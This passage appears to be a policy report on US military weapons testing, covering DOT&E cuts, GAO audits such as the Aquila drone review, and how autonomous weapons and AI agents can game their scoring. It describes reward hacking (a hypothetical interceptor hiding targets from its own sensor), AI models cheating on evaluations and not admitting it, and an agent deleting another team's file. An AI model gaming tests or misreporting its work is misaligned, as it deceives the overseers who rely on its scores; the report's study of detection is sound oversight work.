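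Critics reply that the second opinion is valuable because it comes from people who don't answer to the service buying the weapon. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, said the Air Force's own test center might lack the clout to get problems fixed. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, thought the motive for the cuts was to field programs such as Golden Dome, a planned missile defense shield, very quickly. "No testers, no failures," he said. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) also reported that, according to unnamed sources, the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing had helped trigger the cuts. The public evidence for this serious allegation is thin.

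The estimated savings of $300 million are about 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's annual hardware portfolio, which the office is supposed to check and the Stimson Center puts at $315 billion. Responsible Statecraft notes that independent assessments have found that operational testing doesn't cause undue delay, though the Secretary's argument is much stronger if the office does delay weapons that troops need urgently. The Pentagon could answer those assessments with its own review, but in August 2026 Warren and Norcross were still asking for the analysis behind the cuts and the savings estimate.

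Congress has pushed back a little. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. The administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs.

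### Using more of the company's data

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wants to use data from a weapon's whole life, including contractor testing. It plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software so that problems show up early, and it supports statistical methods for combining results from separate tests. The office also has a manual on testing AI-enabled systems.

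The idea predates the staff cuts. In 2021, before he became director, Nickolas Guertin told senators that early, realistic testing allows affordable changes. In August 2024, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned that the gap between developmental and operational testing could add cost and delay.

The Stimson Center objects that testers who help develop a weapon gain a stake in its success. It also warns that testing components early can hide faults in the complete system. Every part of the search drone might work while the drone flies too high to see a truck. Stimson also cites the F-35, which had 871 open deficiencies in 2020. It blames them on a needlessly complex design and an unrealistic budget and schedule, which pushed the jet into operational testing before it was ready. Merging the test stages wouldn't have fixed those problems.

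For an autonomous system, the result would depend on which company data the office received and how it used them. Suppose the drone company gives the office the step-by-step traces from its 40,000 simulated searches while the software is still learning. An analyst could see that the drone always climbs and ask why, months before a soldier uses it. No operational test could reveal the problem that early, and the company could fix it by changing the reward.

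But suppose the company sends only a summary, which counts a flight as successful if the camera covers the search area. It reports 190 successes in 200 flights. To save time, the Army cuts the soldiers' test to ten missions, and the drone finds the trucks in two of them. If evaluators simply pool the results, the success rate is

(190 + 2) ÷ (200 + 10) = 91 percent,

although the drone failed in eight of the ten missions that resembled combat. A competent statistician wouldn't pool these numbers, because the company and the soldiers measured different things and got very different results. But someone has to look closely enough to notice, and the office has lost many of the people who would. DOT&E itself lists a lack of operational context in developmental testing among the limits it found in fiscal 2025.

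The safest approach would be for the office to use company data to decide what to test and to explain failures, but to base its verdict mainly on missions that soldiers fly. The office would lose some of the savings it hopes for, but a flattering company score could no longer outweigh poor results from those missions.

The test office would still need the traces. If the program office bought only a summary, that summary may be all the Defense Department has for an action officer to read.

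## What congressional auditors have found about test data held by contractors

When a company keeps its detailed test data and delivers only a summary, Congress can ask GAO to investigate. GAO's auditors can find out much more than someone reading the operational test office's annual report, but they examine only a few programs and mostly see what the government already has.

### How a GAO review works

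GAO's congressional protocols, last updated in 2017, set the order in which it takes on work. Reviews required by law or by a committee report come first. Requests from congressional leaders and senior committee members come next, followed by requests from other members, so a junior member who hears about a bad drone test from an engineer may have to wait. GAO also considers whether the matter is before a court or under criminal investigation, so a whistleblower's lawsuit can delay or prevent an audit of the same test.

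A 1921 law requires federal agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and finances, including any test reports held by a program office. The company's own files are harder for GAO to get, because access depends largely on the contract's terms, such as the access clause that larger prototype agreements normally include.

GAO expects an agency to hold an opening meeting within 14 days of a request. The audit then takes months or years. When the auditors have a draft, the agency normally gets up to 30 days to comment, and the member of Congress who asked for the review can delay publication for up to 30 more days.

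The Defense Department can take months to comment on a GAO draft. GAO sent the department its draft review of weapon testing policy in June 2025 and got written comments in November. That same month, the Secretary of Defense ordered an overhaul of the acquisition system that included less oversight of testing. GAO published the review in December without assessing the changes.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the broadest regular check, covers 104 expensive programs, including 23 on the middle tier of acquisition. It would not cover a cheap search drone. Program offices supply part of the information through a questionnaire.

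### Six weapons in 1988

In June 1987, four House members asked GAO whether the tests overseen by the operational test office were sound and whether the office's reports to Congress were complete and accurate. GAO answered 13 months later in *Weapons Testing* (1988).

The auditors looked for major conventional weapons that had recently reached the decision on full production. Ten qualified, and they chose six:

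- the Army's improved scout helicopter and its Aquila drone
- the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile and the air defense system on a new destroyer
- the Air Force's infrared Maverick missile and LANTIRN, a pair of pods that help pilots navigate and aim at night

The congressional auditors assessed each test with the same questions, such as whether the operators were typical troops and whether the conclusions matched the data. They took their standards mainly from the Defense Department's own rules and the test director's testimony, so officials had little reason to call them unfair.

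| Problem GAO found | Weapons affected |
|---|---|
| The test didn't put the equipment under realistic stress | 6 of 6 |
| The service's test agency drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support, or didn't qualify them enough | 6 of 6 |
| The analysis rested on questionable assumptions | 5 of 6 |
| The operators weren't typical troops | 4 of 6 |
| The operational test office gave Congress incomplete statements about the quality of the testing | 5 of 6 |
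| The office gave Congress inaccurate statements about the quality of the testing | 5 of 6 |
| The office gave a favorable verdict on the weapon that the evidence didn't support | 4 of 5 |

Most of what the office left out of its reports to Congress concerned the limits of the tests. It also omitted some bad results for the destroyer and LANTIRN. It didn't report that the Navy's testers had called one Tomahawk problem "urgent." Its report on the scout helicopter didn't mention that the Army's testers felt they had lost control of the test, or that the reliability data were poor.

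GAO found no inaccurate statement that made a weapon look worse than it was. If the errors had been careless, some of them should have made weapons look worse.

The result of the helicopter test depended on which detections the Army's evaluators counted. Crews made 120 daytime detections, but the evaluators used only the 88 from attack missions to calculate the average range. The helicopter met its requirement with those 88 but not with all 120, and the evaluators gave no reason for leaving out the other 32. Contractors employed 17 of the 31 people at the first conference to score the helicopter's reliability.

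The six weapons GAO reviewed can't represent all weapons testing in the 1980s, let alone testing today. The operational test office was new and short of staff, and two of the weapons had finished important tests before the office had a permanent director. GAO took only informal comments from the office, so the published review doesn't include a formal defense.

The auditors had trouble getting information too. Much of the office's advice to the services was never written down, and some staff wouldn't list their successes because they thought publicity would reduce their influence. Eleanor Chelimsky (1988), who ran the GAO division responsible for the review, told a House panel that GAO hadn't received all the documents it requested. GAO got some of the office's own documents only from other sources.

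### The Aquila drone

Of the six weapons, the Aquila was most like the search drone. The Army wanted it to find enemy vehicles beyond the view of troops on the ground and mark them with a laser for artillery. A computer flew the aircraft along a planned route that soldiers could change, but the soldiers had to spot the targets themselves on a video screen. It was therefore less autonomous than the search drone, but in both cases testers had to decide what counted as a successful search.

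The Army ran the operational test at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987. According to GAO, the Army's evaluators calculated three detection rates for groups of moving vehicles. The number of groups detected was the same each time, and only the total they divided by changed:

| Groups of vehicles included in the total | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| All groups in the areas the crew had orders to search | 23% |
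| Groups in the areas the aircraft reached | 31% |
| Groups that came within the camera's view | 42% |

The evaluators based their overall conclusion on the 42 percent figure, which is useful to an engineer who wants to know how well the crew and camera work together. But a commander who sends a drone to watch a valley needs the 23 percent figure, because tanks the drone never looked at can still attack.

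The passing marks had a similar weakness. The Army wanted 80 percent of launches to succeed, the crew to find 30 percent of stationary groups, and half of the laser-guided shells to hit a stationary tank once the crew had found it. If those chances are independent, an Aquila that exactly met all of the marks would hit a stationary target in only

0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 12 percent

of attempts. GAO criticized the Army for not working out whether meeting the criteria would make the system useful, though it acknowledged that several missions on one flight would improve the odds.

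The contractor was also too involved in the test and its scoring. Its technicians were there to collect data, but one walked into the control station and gave the crew unsolicited advice about failed launches. The company took some equipment back to its own plant for repair, where nobody collected data for the operational test. Its representatives were supposed only to answer questions at the scoring conferences, but they argued, once for about three hours, and several incidents ended up with milder classifications. The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed that the contractor's involvement in both had been illegal.

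GAO employees watching the test had raised the issue first. Staff from the operational test office were also there. GAO doesn't always arrive after the event, and its presence at this test helped a lot.

Another episode in the test was even closer to specification gaming. The units playing enemy air defenses left after two weeks to take part in another test. The Aquila's operators knew that nobody was trying to shoot the aircraft down anymore, so they flew it in a way that would have been unsafe in a war, in order to detect more targets. The test now rewarded flying this way, and software that learns from a score could make the same adjustment without anyone noticing.

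Fewer than half of the Aquila's attempted launches succeeded, yet the Army's evaluators rated its reliability, availability and maintainability "overall satisfactory." The operational test office reported that the test had produced enough data to address every issue, but GAO disagreed. The Army put off its production decision, the department then proposed ending the program in its fiscal 1989 budget, and the Aquila never entered service. GAO called the proposal a budget decision, though the test results probably weakened the case for the program.

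### The T-7A and the December 2025 review

GAO's 2025 review of testing policy had a different purpose, which was to tell Congress how the department was modernizing its testing. GAO compared the department's policies with the methods that leading companies use to develop products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, and regularly ask users for feedback. They also use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product updated with data from the real one.

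The auditors examined documents from eight programs:

- Air Force: the T-7A training jet, the F-35, and new sensors for the F-22
- Army: a combat headset, a long-range assault aircraft, and the XM30 infantry vehicle
- Navy: the *Ford* class of aircraft carriers and a landing craft

GAO excluded classified programs and those with a lot of sensitive information. None of the eight programs it reviewed is mainly an autonomous weapon, although the XM30 used to be called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. The auditors looked for programs that might be using modern design tools or test methods, so the sample was probably better than average in this respect. Even so, none of the acquisition strategies and test plans they reviewed discussed using digital twins to test and improve the weapon in repeated cycles.

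Boeing is building the T-7A jet to replace the Air Force's old T-38 trainers. The program's acquisition strategy, its overall plan for buying the jet, did not describe giving testers timely access to Boeing's test data or digital model. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), an article on GAO's review, adds that officials had trouble getting the data on time and that cybersecurity rules made large files hard to transfer. Testers told GAO that on some Air Force programs, getting data and models from the contractor had taken an extra year of negotiations.

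DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* reported that the T-7A's developmental tests in fiscal 2025 used prototypes that the contractor owned and operated, alongside other development aircraft. The operational test office monitored the tests and planned to write a report from the data before a production decision in early 2026. Operational testing would not begin until fiscal 2027. Aviation Week's *T-7A Test Delays Continue, Production Decision Imminent* reported that tests were slipping as the decision approached.

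Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Air Force and Boeing have also disagreed about what data their contract requires Boeing to provide. An Air Force official acknowledged that the data needed to maintain the jet might cost extra, on top of the $9.2 billion contract. Maintenance data aren't test data, but the bargaining problem is similar, because once the government has signed a contract, it may have to buy any data it didn't ask for from the only company that has them.

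GAO mostly blamed the government's own planning. It didn't accuse Boeing of hiding a failure, and these findings don't show that Boeing hid one. Officials on nearly half the programs said they hadn't asked testers for advice when they wrote the acquisition strategy, and some programs hadn't yet formed a test team. Army testers said they had to go through the program manager to get data. Navy testers said program managers had little incentive to contact them early, since many programs prefer to put off testing while they deal with other problems.

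A tester consulted early enough to see the search drone's draft contract could ask for a working copy of the company's simulator and run searches in it independently.

### The 13 recommendations

GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve were the same three policy changes, addressed separately to the Pentagon's testing officials and each of the three military departments. GAO wanted testers to help shape acquisition strategies, including the terms for access to digital models, test plans to use those models in repeated cycles of testing, and programs to have written agreements for getting regular feedback from users. In the remaining recommendation, GAO asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to require testers' input in its own policies.

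The department accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026, according to GAO's online tracker:

| Who must act | Recommendations | Response in the December 2025 review | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testing officials | 3 | Partly accepted | End of 2026 |
| Air Force | 3 | Accepted | End of 2026 |
| Army | 3 | Accepted | End of 2027 |
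| Navy | 3 | Partly accepted two and rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the other |
| Pentagon acquisition office | 1 | Accepted | January 2028 |

(The tracker swaps the responses of the Air Force and the Pentagon testing officials, but the totals are the same.)

An agency's acceptance of GAO's recommendations may not lead to much change. The Air Force accepted its recommendations from GAO but argued that its existing policy already satisfied two of them. GAO replied that the policy needed substantial changes. The Pentagon's testing officials said they couldn't require testers' input into acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its own rules, a change that may take until 2028.

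The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements, saying that its policy already directs programs to work with sailors and other users when choosing what to test. GAO replied that this wasn't the same as having a process for getting users' views throughout testing. The difference would matter for the search drone, because a user who flew it every month would probably complain that it never found anything. The Navy has since said that it will recommend inviting fleet representatives to join test teams.

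The department also asked how much this would cost and save. GAO agreed that officials should weigh the costs but didn't provide an estimate. The missing estimate matters because Air Force and Navy testers told the auditors that they depend on program budgets to pay for digital tools. A small program might have to choose between a digital model and more flight tests.

### What recurs, and what GAO has not examined

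Complaints about test data predate the operational test office. GAO (1972) reviewed 13 weapons with an estimated total cost of more than $46 billion and found problems with the availability of complete and valid test data. Most of the weapons also lacked adequate test plans.

Evaluators and contractors have also long praised systems in vague terms. The Army's evaluators wrote that the scout helicopter had shown "vast superiority" over its rivals, but GAO found that it was clearly better in only two of five areas. Boeing similarly used the word "excellent" after the 1997 missile test. Readers can't check such claims without the underlying numbers.

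These reviews can't show how common such problems are, because GAO chose a few programs and asked different questions each time. They suggest that new rules alone haven't solved the problem of access. In 1988, GAO thought the existing law and directives were adequate and wanted officials to follow them better, but in 2025 it wanted the policies rewritten.

Neither the 1988 review nor the 2025 review compared a company's full test records with what the company gave the government. That comparison would be the most direct way to find out how many failures companies don't report. GAO's work on the 1997 missile test came closer, but the auditors didn't process the raw signals.

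The 1988 and December 2025 reviews cover weapon testing broadly, but neither addresses specification gaming, in which a system earns a good score in the wrong way. The 1988 review is older than the term. GAO has published separate work on military AI, so its auditors may have considered the problem elsewhere.

The auditors came closest when they criticized badly chosen criteria. Chelimsky told the House panel that in some tests from the 1980s, the weapon was "successful but the mission it was designed to carry out was not." She was describing criteria that ignored the limits of other equipment. For example, the Army's plan for the Aquila drone counted a failed artillery mission as a success for the drone if something else was clearly at fault. The auditors could spot this by comparing the written criteria with the mission. The same comparison might lead them to ask why the search drone's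 score depends on how much ground its camera covers.

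## How an autonomous weapon could pass a test by gaming it

Software can adapt to a flawed test much as the Aquila's crews did, usually during training. Engineers often train autonomous software through reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes. They write a formula that awards points for what the software does in a simulator. At first the software acts almost at random. After each batch of simulated missions, a learning algorithm adjusts the software to make actions that led to points more likely. The algorithm may repeat this millions of times without ever comparing the software's behavior with what the engineers intended, which is how reward hacking arises.

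Engineers use a stand-in for the intended result because the result itself is often hard to measure or comes too late to be useful in training. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in training software to fly simulated fighter jets. Software that is rewarded only when a fight ends has little to learn from. Engineers can add smaller rewards along the way, perhaps for getting behind the enemy, but DeMay and colleagues warn that these tend to encourage behavior that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game." They preferred to start with easy fights and gradually make them harder, which can remove the need for extra rewards.

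The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. If a company writes fifty versions of a program by hand and keeps the one with the highest score, it is selecting for anything that raises the score. This gives an advantage to any version that happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

### Malfunction, poor generalization and fraud

Other problems can make a weapon fall short of its test results, but they leave different evidence. The table compares them for a drone that defends a base against other drones:

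| Problem | Example | Test score | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A sensor cable breaks | Falls | Anyone who sees the drone stop working |
| Poor generalization | The software learned in clear skies and can't find targets in fog | Falls if the test includes fog | Nobody, until someone flies it in fog |
| Specification gaming | The drone earns points without stopping the attackers | Stays high | Possibly nobody |
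| Fraud | An employee deletes the failed runs | Stays high | The employee |

Testers can find poor generalization by testing in more varied conditions, because the score drops when the weapon fails. If the weapon is gaming the test, the score can stay high even in conditions where the weapon fails, so adding more conditions doesn't help unless the testers also measure something else.

Gaming and fraud can produce the same misleading report, but fraud requires a person to know that the report is misleading. If the company's managers learn that the drone is exploiting its scoring rule and keep quoting the score to get paid, an engineering problem could become fraud.

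### An interceptor that loses its targets

Suppose a company is developing that base-defense drone, which stops attackers by ramming them. Its computer keeps a track, a running record of position and speed, for each attacker its sensor is following. In the simulator, the engineers award one point each time a hostile track closes, which happens when the sensor hasn't detected the target for a few seconds. This seems reasonable, since a destroyed target disappears from the sensor.

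A target also disappears if the interceptor turns until its own wing blocks the sensor's view. This takes three seconds and always works, whereas chasing a fast attacker might take forty seconds and often fails. The software earns one point for a disappearance either way, so with enough training it learns to chase the easy targets and turn away from the hard ones.

The company then runs a simulated test with 2,000 hostile tracks:

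| What happened | Tracks | Closed? | Attacker stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone intercepted the target | 1,200 | Yes | Yes |
| The drone flew so that its sensor lost the target | 700 | Yes | No |
| The track was still open at the end | 100 | No | No |

The score is

(1,200 + 700) ÷ 2,000 = 95 percent,

but the share of attackers that the drone stopped is only

1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60 percent.

The Army requires 90 percent, so the drone passes. The scoring criteria count a closed track as a success, so nobody logs a failure. An official who reads the report would think 100 attackers got through, when 800 did.

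The scoring rule may have looked fine when the engineers chose it. Suppose an early version of the software intercepted 900 targets and lost another 50 by accident. It would have scored 47.5 percent, close to its true success rate of 45 percent. Training then doubled the score but raised the true rate by only a third. A company that checks its scoring rule against an early version therefore learns little about whether the rule still works for the final one.

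A more realistic simulator wouldn't solve the problem either. The drone's sensor would lose the targets in a real flight too, so a live test scored from the drone's own sensor log would also give about 95 percent. Testers need a measurement that the drone can't affect, such as a range radar that follows every attacker or a count of the wreckage. This is easier in a simulator, because the program has to calculate each target's true position anyway.

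A realistic operational test would probably expose gaming this common, as with the search drone. If soldiers sent twenty drones to attack a base, an average of eight would get through, rather than the one expected from the company's score.

### How many test runs it takes

Rare gaming is much harder to catch. Suppose the company's engineers find the problem and partly correct it, so that the interceptor now turns away from a target in only 2 percent of missions. If each mission has the same chance *p* of gaming, and the missions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* missions is

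1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The term in brackets is the chance that a single mission is clean. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all of them are. With *p* at 2 percent, 30 missions reveal the gaming 45 percent of the time, and 150 missions reveal it 95 percent of the time:

| Share of missions with gaming | 10 missions | 30 missions | 150 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
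| 2 percent | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 3% | 14% |

A government trial with 30 live missions would therefore be slightly more likely to miss the 2 percent problem than to find it. Even if the problem appears in none of the 30 missions, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 9.5 percent.

Commanders can't plan for a 2 percent failure rate that the score leaves out. Most weapons miss more often than that, but ordinary misses show up in the score. An enemy who worked out what made the interceptor turn away could also cause the failure on every mission.

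The formula assumes that testers recognize gaming when it happens. A drone that loses a target to game the test looks much like one with a weak sensor, and a busy scoring conference might record the loss as a sensor fault. If testers recognize only half the cases, the chance of finding the problem falls from 45 percent to 26 percent in 30 missions, and from 95 percent to 78 percent in 150 missions.

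### When the runs aren't independent

The formula also works only if every mission is a new chance to see the problem, but gaming often depends on the situation. If the interceptor turns away only from attackers that approach low over water, the Army could test it over a desert range for years and never see it turn away.

Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose the Army flies 150 missions but uses only 15 scenarios, ten times each, and the software always does the same thing in a given scenario. If 2 percent of possible scenarios trigger the gaming, the Army has 15 chances to find it instead of 150, and the probability drops from 95 percent to

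1 − 0.98^15 = 26 percent.

Tests of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, show this kind of clustering. CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, searched its records in 2025 for what it calls grader gaming. On a hacking benchmark with 15 tasks, several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks. On a programming benchmark with 498 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by gaming them. If the model could game only those five, a tester who picked 30 tasks at random would have a 73 percent chance of missing all of them, and rerunning the same 30 wouldn't help.

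Cheating can also spread between systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents that could see other agents' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. A drone with fixed flight software can't copy its neighbors, but drones that share plans and adjust to one another might. Testing those drones one at a time could then underestimate how often they cheat.

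Researchers have found that some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. When a company retrains its software, the count of clean missions should arguably restart, because retraining can change behavior that testers have already checked.

### Which company records would show it sooner

The reward definition, the formula that awards the points, is the quickest record to check. Before any flights, a reviewer who reads "one point for each hostile track closed" can ask what else might close a track. This check takes little effort, but it won't catch everything, since the company's engineers also knew the formula and missed the problem.

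Simulator traces are more reliable because they show what the drone did and where each target really was. An analyst can search them for tracks that closed while the target was still flying. In the example, the search would find 700 of the 1,900 closed tracks. Traces are even more useful when gaming is rare. If gaming occurs in 2 percent of missions, a company that simulates 40,000 missions would have about 800 examples on its servers, whereas 30 live missions would produce fewer than one on average.

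Some evidence from programming suggests that examining an AI agent's work detects gaming better than adding tests does. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems that were easy to game, for instance by editing the file that contained the tests. An AI model acting as a judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Code may be easier for a judge to interpret than a drone's flight path, so a company would need to check that the judge works on records of its own system's behavior.

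The versions that a company discards during training can show when the gaming began. If the score jumped from 60 to 85 percent between two versions while the number of interceptions barely changed, an analyst would know to examine the training between those versions. Discarded versions can also reveal loopholes that the company found and closed, which would help government testers decide what to check in the final version.

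### AlphaDogfight

There is little public evidence of military software gaming its tests. The 2023 story about a "rogue" Air Force drone that attacked its operator described a thought experiment. The best-known example of military software learning an unexpected tactic comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to see whether AI could learn basic air combat.

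Eight teams trained software to fly simulated F-16 fighters. In the August 2020 final, the programs fought each other with guns, and the winner then fought an experienced Air Force pilot who wore a virtual reality headset. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the contest and beat the pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

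Heron's software flew straight at its opponents, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported that pilots in training normally can't fly at each other head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The distance limit is mainly meant to prevent accidents, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Against the other programs, Heron's software scored 213 kills and had its own plane destroyed 16 times.

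The tactic can be called gaming partly because it benefited from the simulator's simplifications. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the software had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight. The pilots interviewed by GTRI (2020), a Georgia Tech research institute whose team came sixth, had emphasized getting behind an opponent and staying there. GTRI also acknowledged a gap between the simulator and live flight.

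However, the goal was to shoot down the opponent, and Heron's software did. The contest had no rule against head-on attacks, and a pilot in a real war might take the same shot. AlphaDogfight is therefore a weaker example of gaming than the interceptor, whose score counted attackers it never stopped. It is better evidence that software will adopt a dangerous tactic if the simulator doesn't penalize the danger.

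Everyone could see the tactic because the organizers broadcast the final, and an outside laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), ran the simulator. If a company had run the same software in a private test and reported only the 213 wins, the government would not have learned how the software achieved them.

The contest also shows that companies and laboratories can keep the records that would reveal gaming. DeMay and colleagues explain that APL trained its own programs by having each new version fight earlier ones, so its system stored a library of old versions. Host's *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that Heron reviewed replays of its software's flights with a subcontractor to find performance problems.

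DARPA planned from the start to move from simulators to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. The later flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a digital test environment, flights in the X-62A to explore new AI behavior, and uncrewed test flights for final validation. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an F-16 flown by AI on May 2, 2024, after preparatory tests that began in April.

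Testing in stages gives engineers a chance to catch a tactic that works only in the simulator. It is less useful against a bad scoring rule, because an interceptor that exploits the rule would score just as well in the air as in the simulator. To catch this, someone has to count the real interceptions at each stage.

### How often AI agents game their tests

Researchers have measured gaming much more thoroughly in general AI agents than in weapons. One case CAISI found closely resembles the interceptor. The agent's task was to exploit a particular software flaw that would make a server stop responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with random data. The automatic scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the agent passed without finding the flaw.

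CAISI reported that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Tests of newer models in 2026 found higher rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

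The institute also asked the models what they had done. They didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. A tester who relies on an autonomous system's own explanation of its behavior could easily miss the problem.

Cheating can also make a system look much more capable than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Cheating was involved in 37.1 percent of the passes, close to the interceptor's share of false successes (700 of 1,900, or 36.8 percent). Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating, but eight of them still passed some runs by cheating under the strictest instructions.

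Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, found the widest range of cheating rates. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), another Chinese news report.

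These figures are useful for comparing models at the two ends of the range but less so for models with similar scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate as 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but closer to breaking a rule than to exploiting a score.

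### How far this carries over to weapons

These percentages can't serve as estimates for a weapon. The agents had options that a small drone's flight software doesn't have, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. The rates also depend on how many loopholes the researchers left open, sometimes deliberately. Depending on how carefully its scoring rule is designed, a weapon might game the rule far less often than these agents did, or might do so on most missions.

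The underlying problem does carry over, because a company can train a drone in the same basic way, by rewarding it according to an automatic score. Differences between models carry over too. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios and found rates from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods have a large effect. The Army therefore can't assume that one company's interceptor won't game its score just because another company's didn't, or that a more capable version will game it less.

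Even the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results would be hard to detect in a short trial. If an interceptor gamed its score in 0.8 percent of missions, a trial of 30 independent missions would have only about a 21 percent chance of revealing it, and a trial of 150 would have about a 70 percent chance.

The measurements are most relevant to weapons that use language models to plan missions or choose between targets, because the researchers tested language models. AISI lists military decision-making among the areas where unintended actions could have very serious consequences. For example, an AI planner might raise its mission success rate by assigning drones only to easy targets, without any drone malfunctioning.

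## What the Pentagon's rules for testing AI require

The search drone and the interceptor both learned by trial and error, and the Defense Department's main rules for testing military AI exclude software that learns this way. Those rules are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous systems and other systems that use AI in 25 pages. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026 and showed no changes to it. The department's planned revision of its testing policies may change the manual.

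### Which kinds of AI the manual covers

The manual applies to every acquisition route, including the middle tier and the software pathway, and to missile defense and highly secret programs. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labeled with the right answers, such as aerial photographs with the trucks marked. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI (which includes language models) or other "advanced types of AI." The department intends to add these when testing procedures mature, but the manual gives no date.

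The exclusion covers most of the systems in which researchers have measured gaming, but there is a fair case for waiting. Testers have well-established ways to measure software that recognizes trucks in photographs, and detailed rules based on untried methods might do more harm than good. The fiscal 2026 defense act may fill part of the gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

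A weapon that learned by trial and error must still undergo any operational testing required by law and the department's general instruction. But it is not covered by the protections the manual adds for AI, such as test data the company has never seen, testers' access to training records, and a duty to record unexpected behavior.

Many weapons will combine several kinds of AI. The search drone might use supervised learning to recognize trucks and reinforcement learning to decide where to fly. The manual doesn't explain how to treat such a drone. A program office could apply the manual to the truck recognizer, find that it works well, and never examine the software that keeps the drone too high for the recognizer to be of any use. (The exclusion isn't entirely tidy either. Test plans must account for "hallucinations," which the manual defines as nonsensical or unfaithful *generated* content.)

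### Test data that the company never sees

The manual divides the data for an AI system into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the company see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the software | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting settings during training | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished software | Yes, so that the company and the testers measure it the same way |
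| Independent test | Evaluating the software under realistic conditions | No |

The independent set can't share any examples with the other three. It has to represent real operations and draw on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defense planning. It should mix familiar situations with new ones and account for faulty inputs. Under the manual, the set should also grow over time.

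Suppose the company's truck recognizer finds 97 percent of the trucks in the shared test photographs but only 70 percent of those in the withheld ones. The company may have taken all its own photographs in summer, so the software learned to look for dark shapes on dry grass. Without the withheld photographs, the Army might not discover the problem until it used the software in winter.

The service's operational test agency withholds the data with help from a "trusted agent," whom the program manager and the testers appoint together. The manual doesn't define this agent or explicitly require the agent to be independent of the company. It also instructs testers to share the "test datasets" with developers in one paragraph and to withhold the "test datasets" in a later one. The later paragraph presumably means the independent set, but a company's lawyer could exploit the inconsistency.

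Withheld data are much less useful against gaming, because they change the test cases but not the scoring. The interceptor would keep its high score even against attacks the company has never seen, as long as the testers counted closed tracks.

### What the scores measure

Test strategies must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the software's answers that are correct. The other two are

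precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all the real targets in the dataset.

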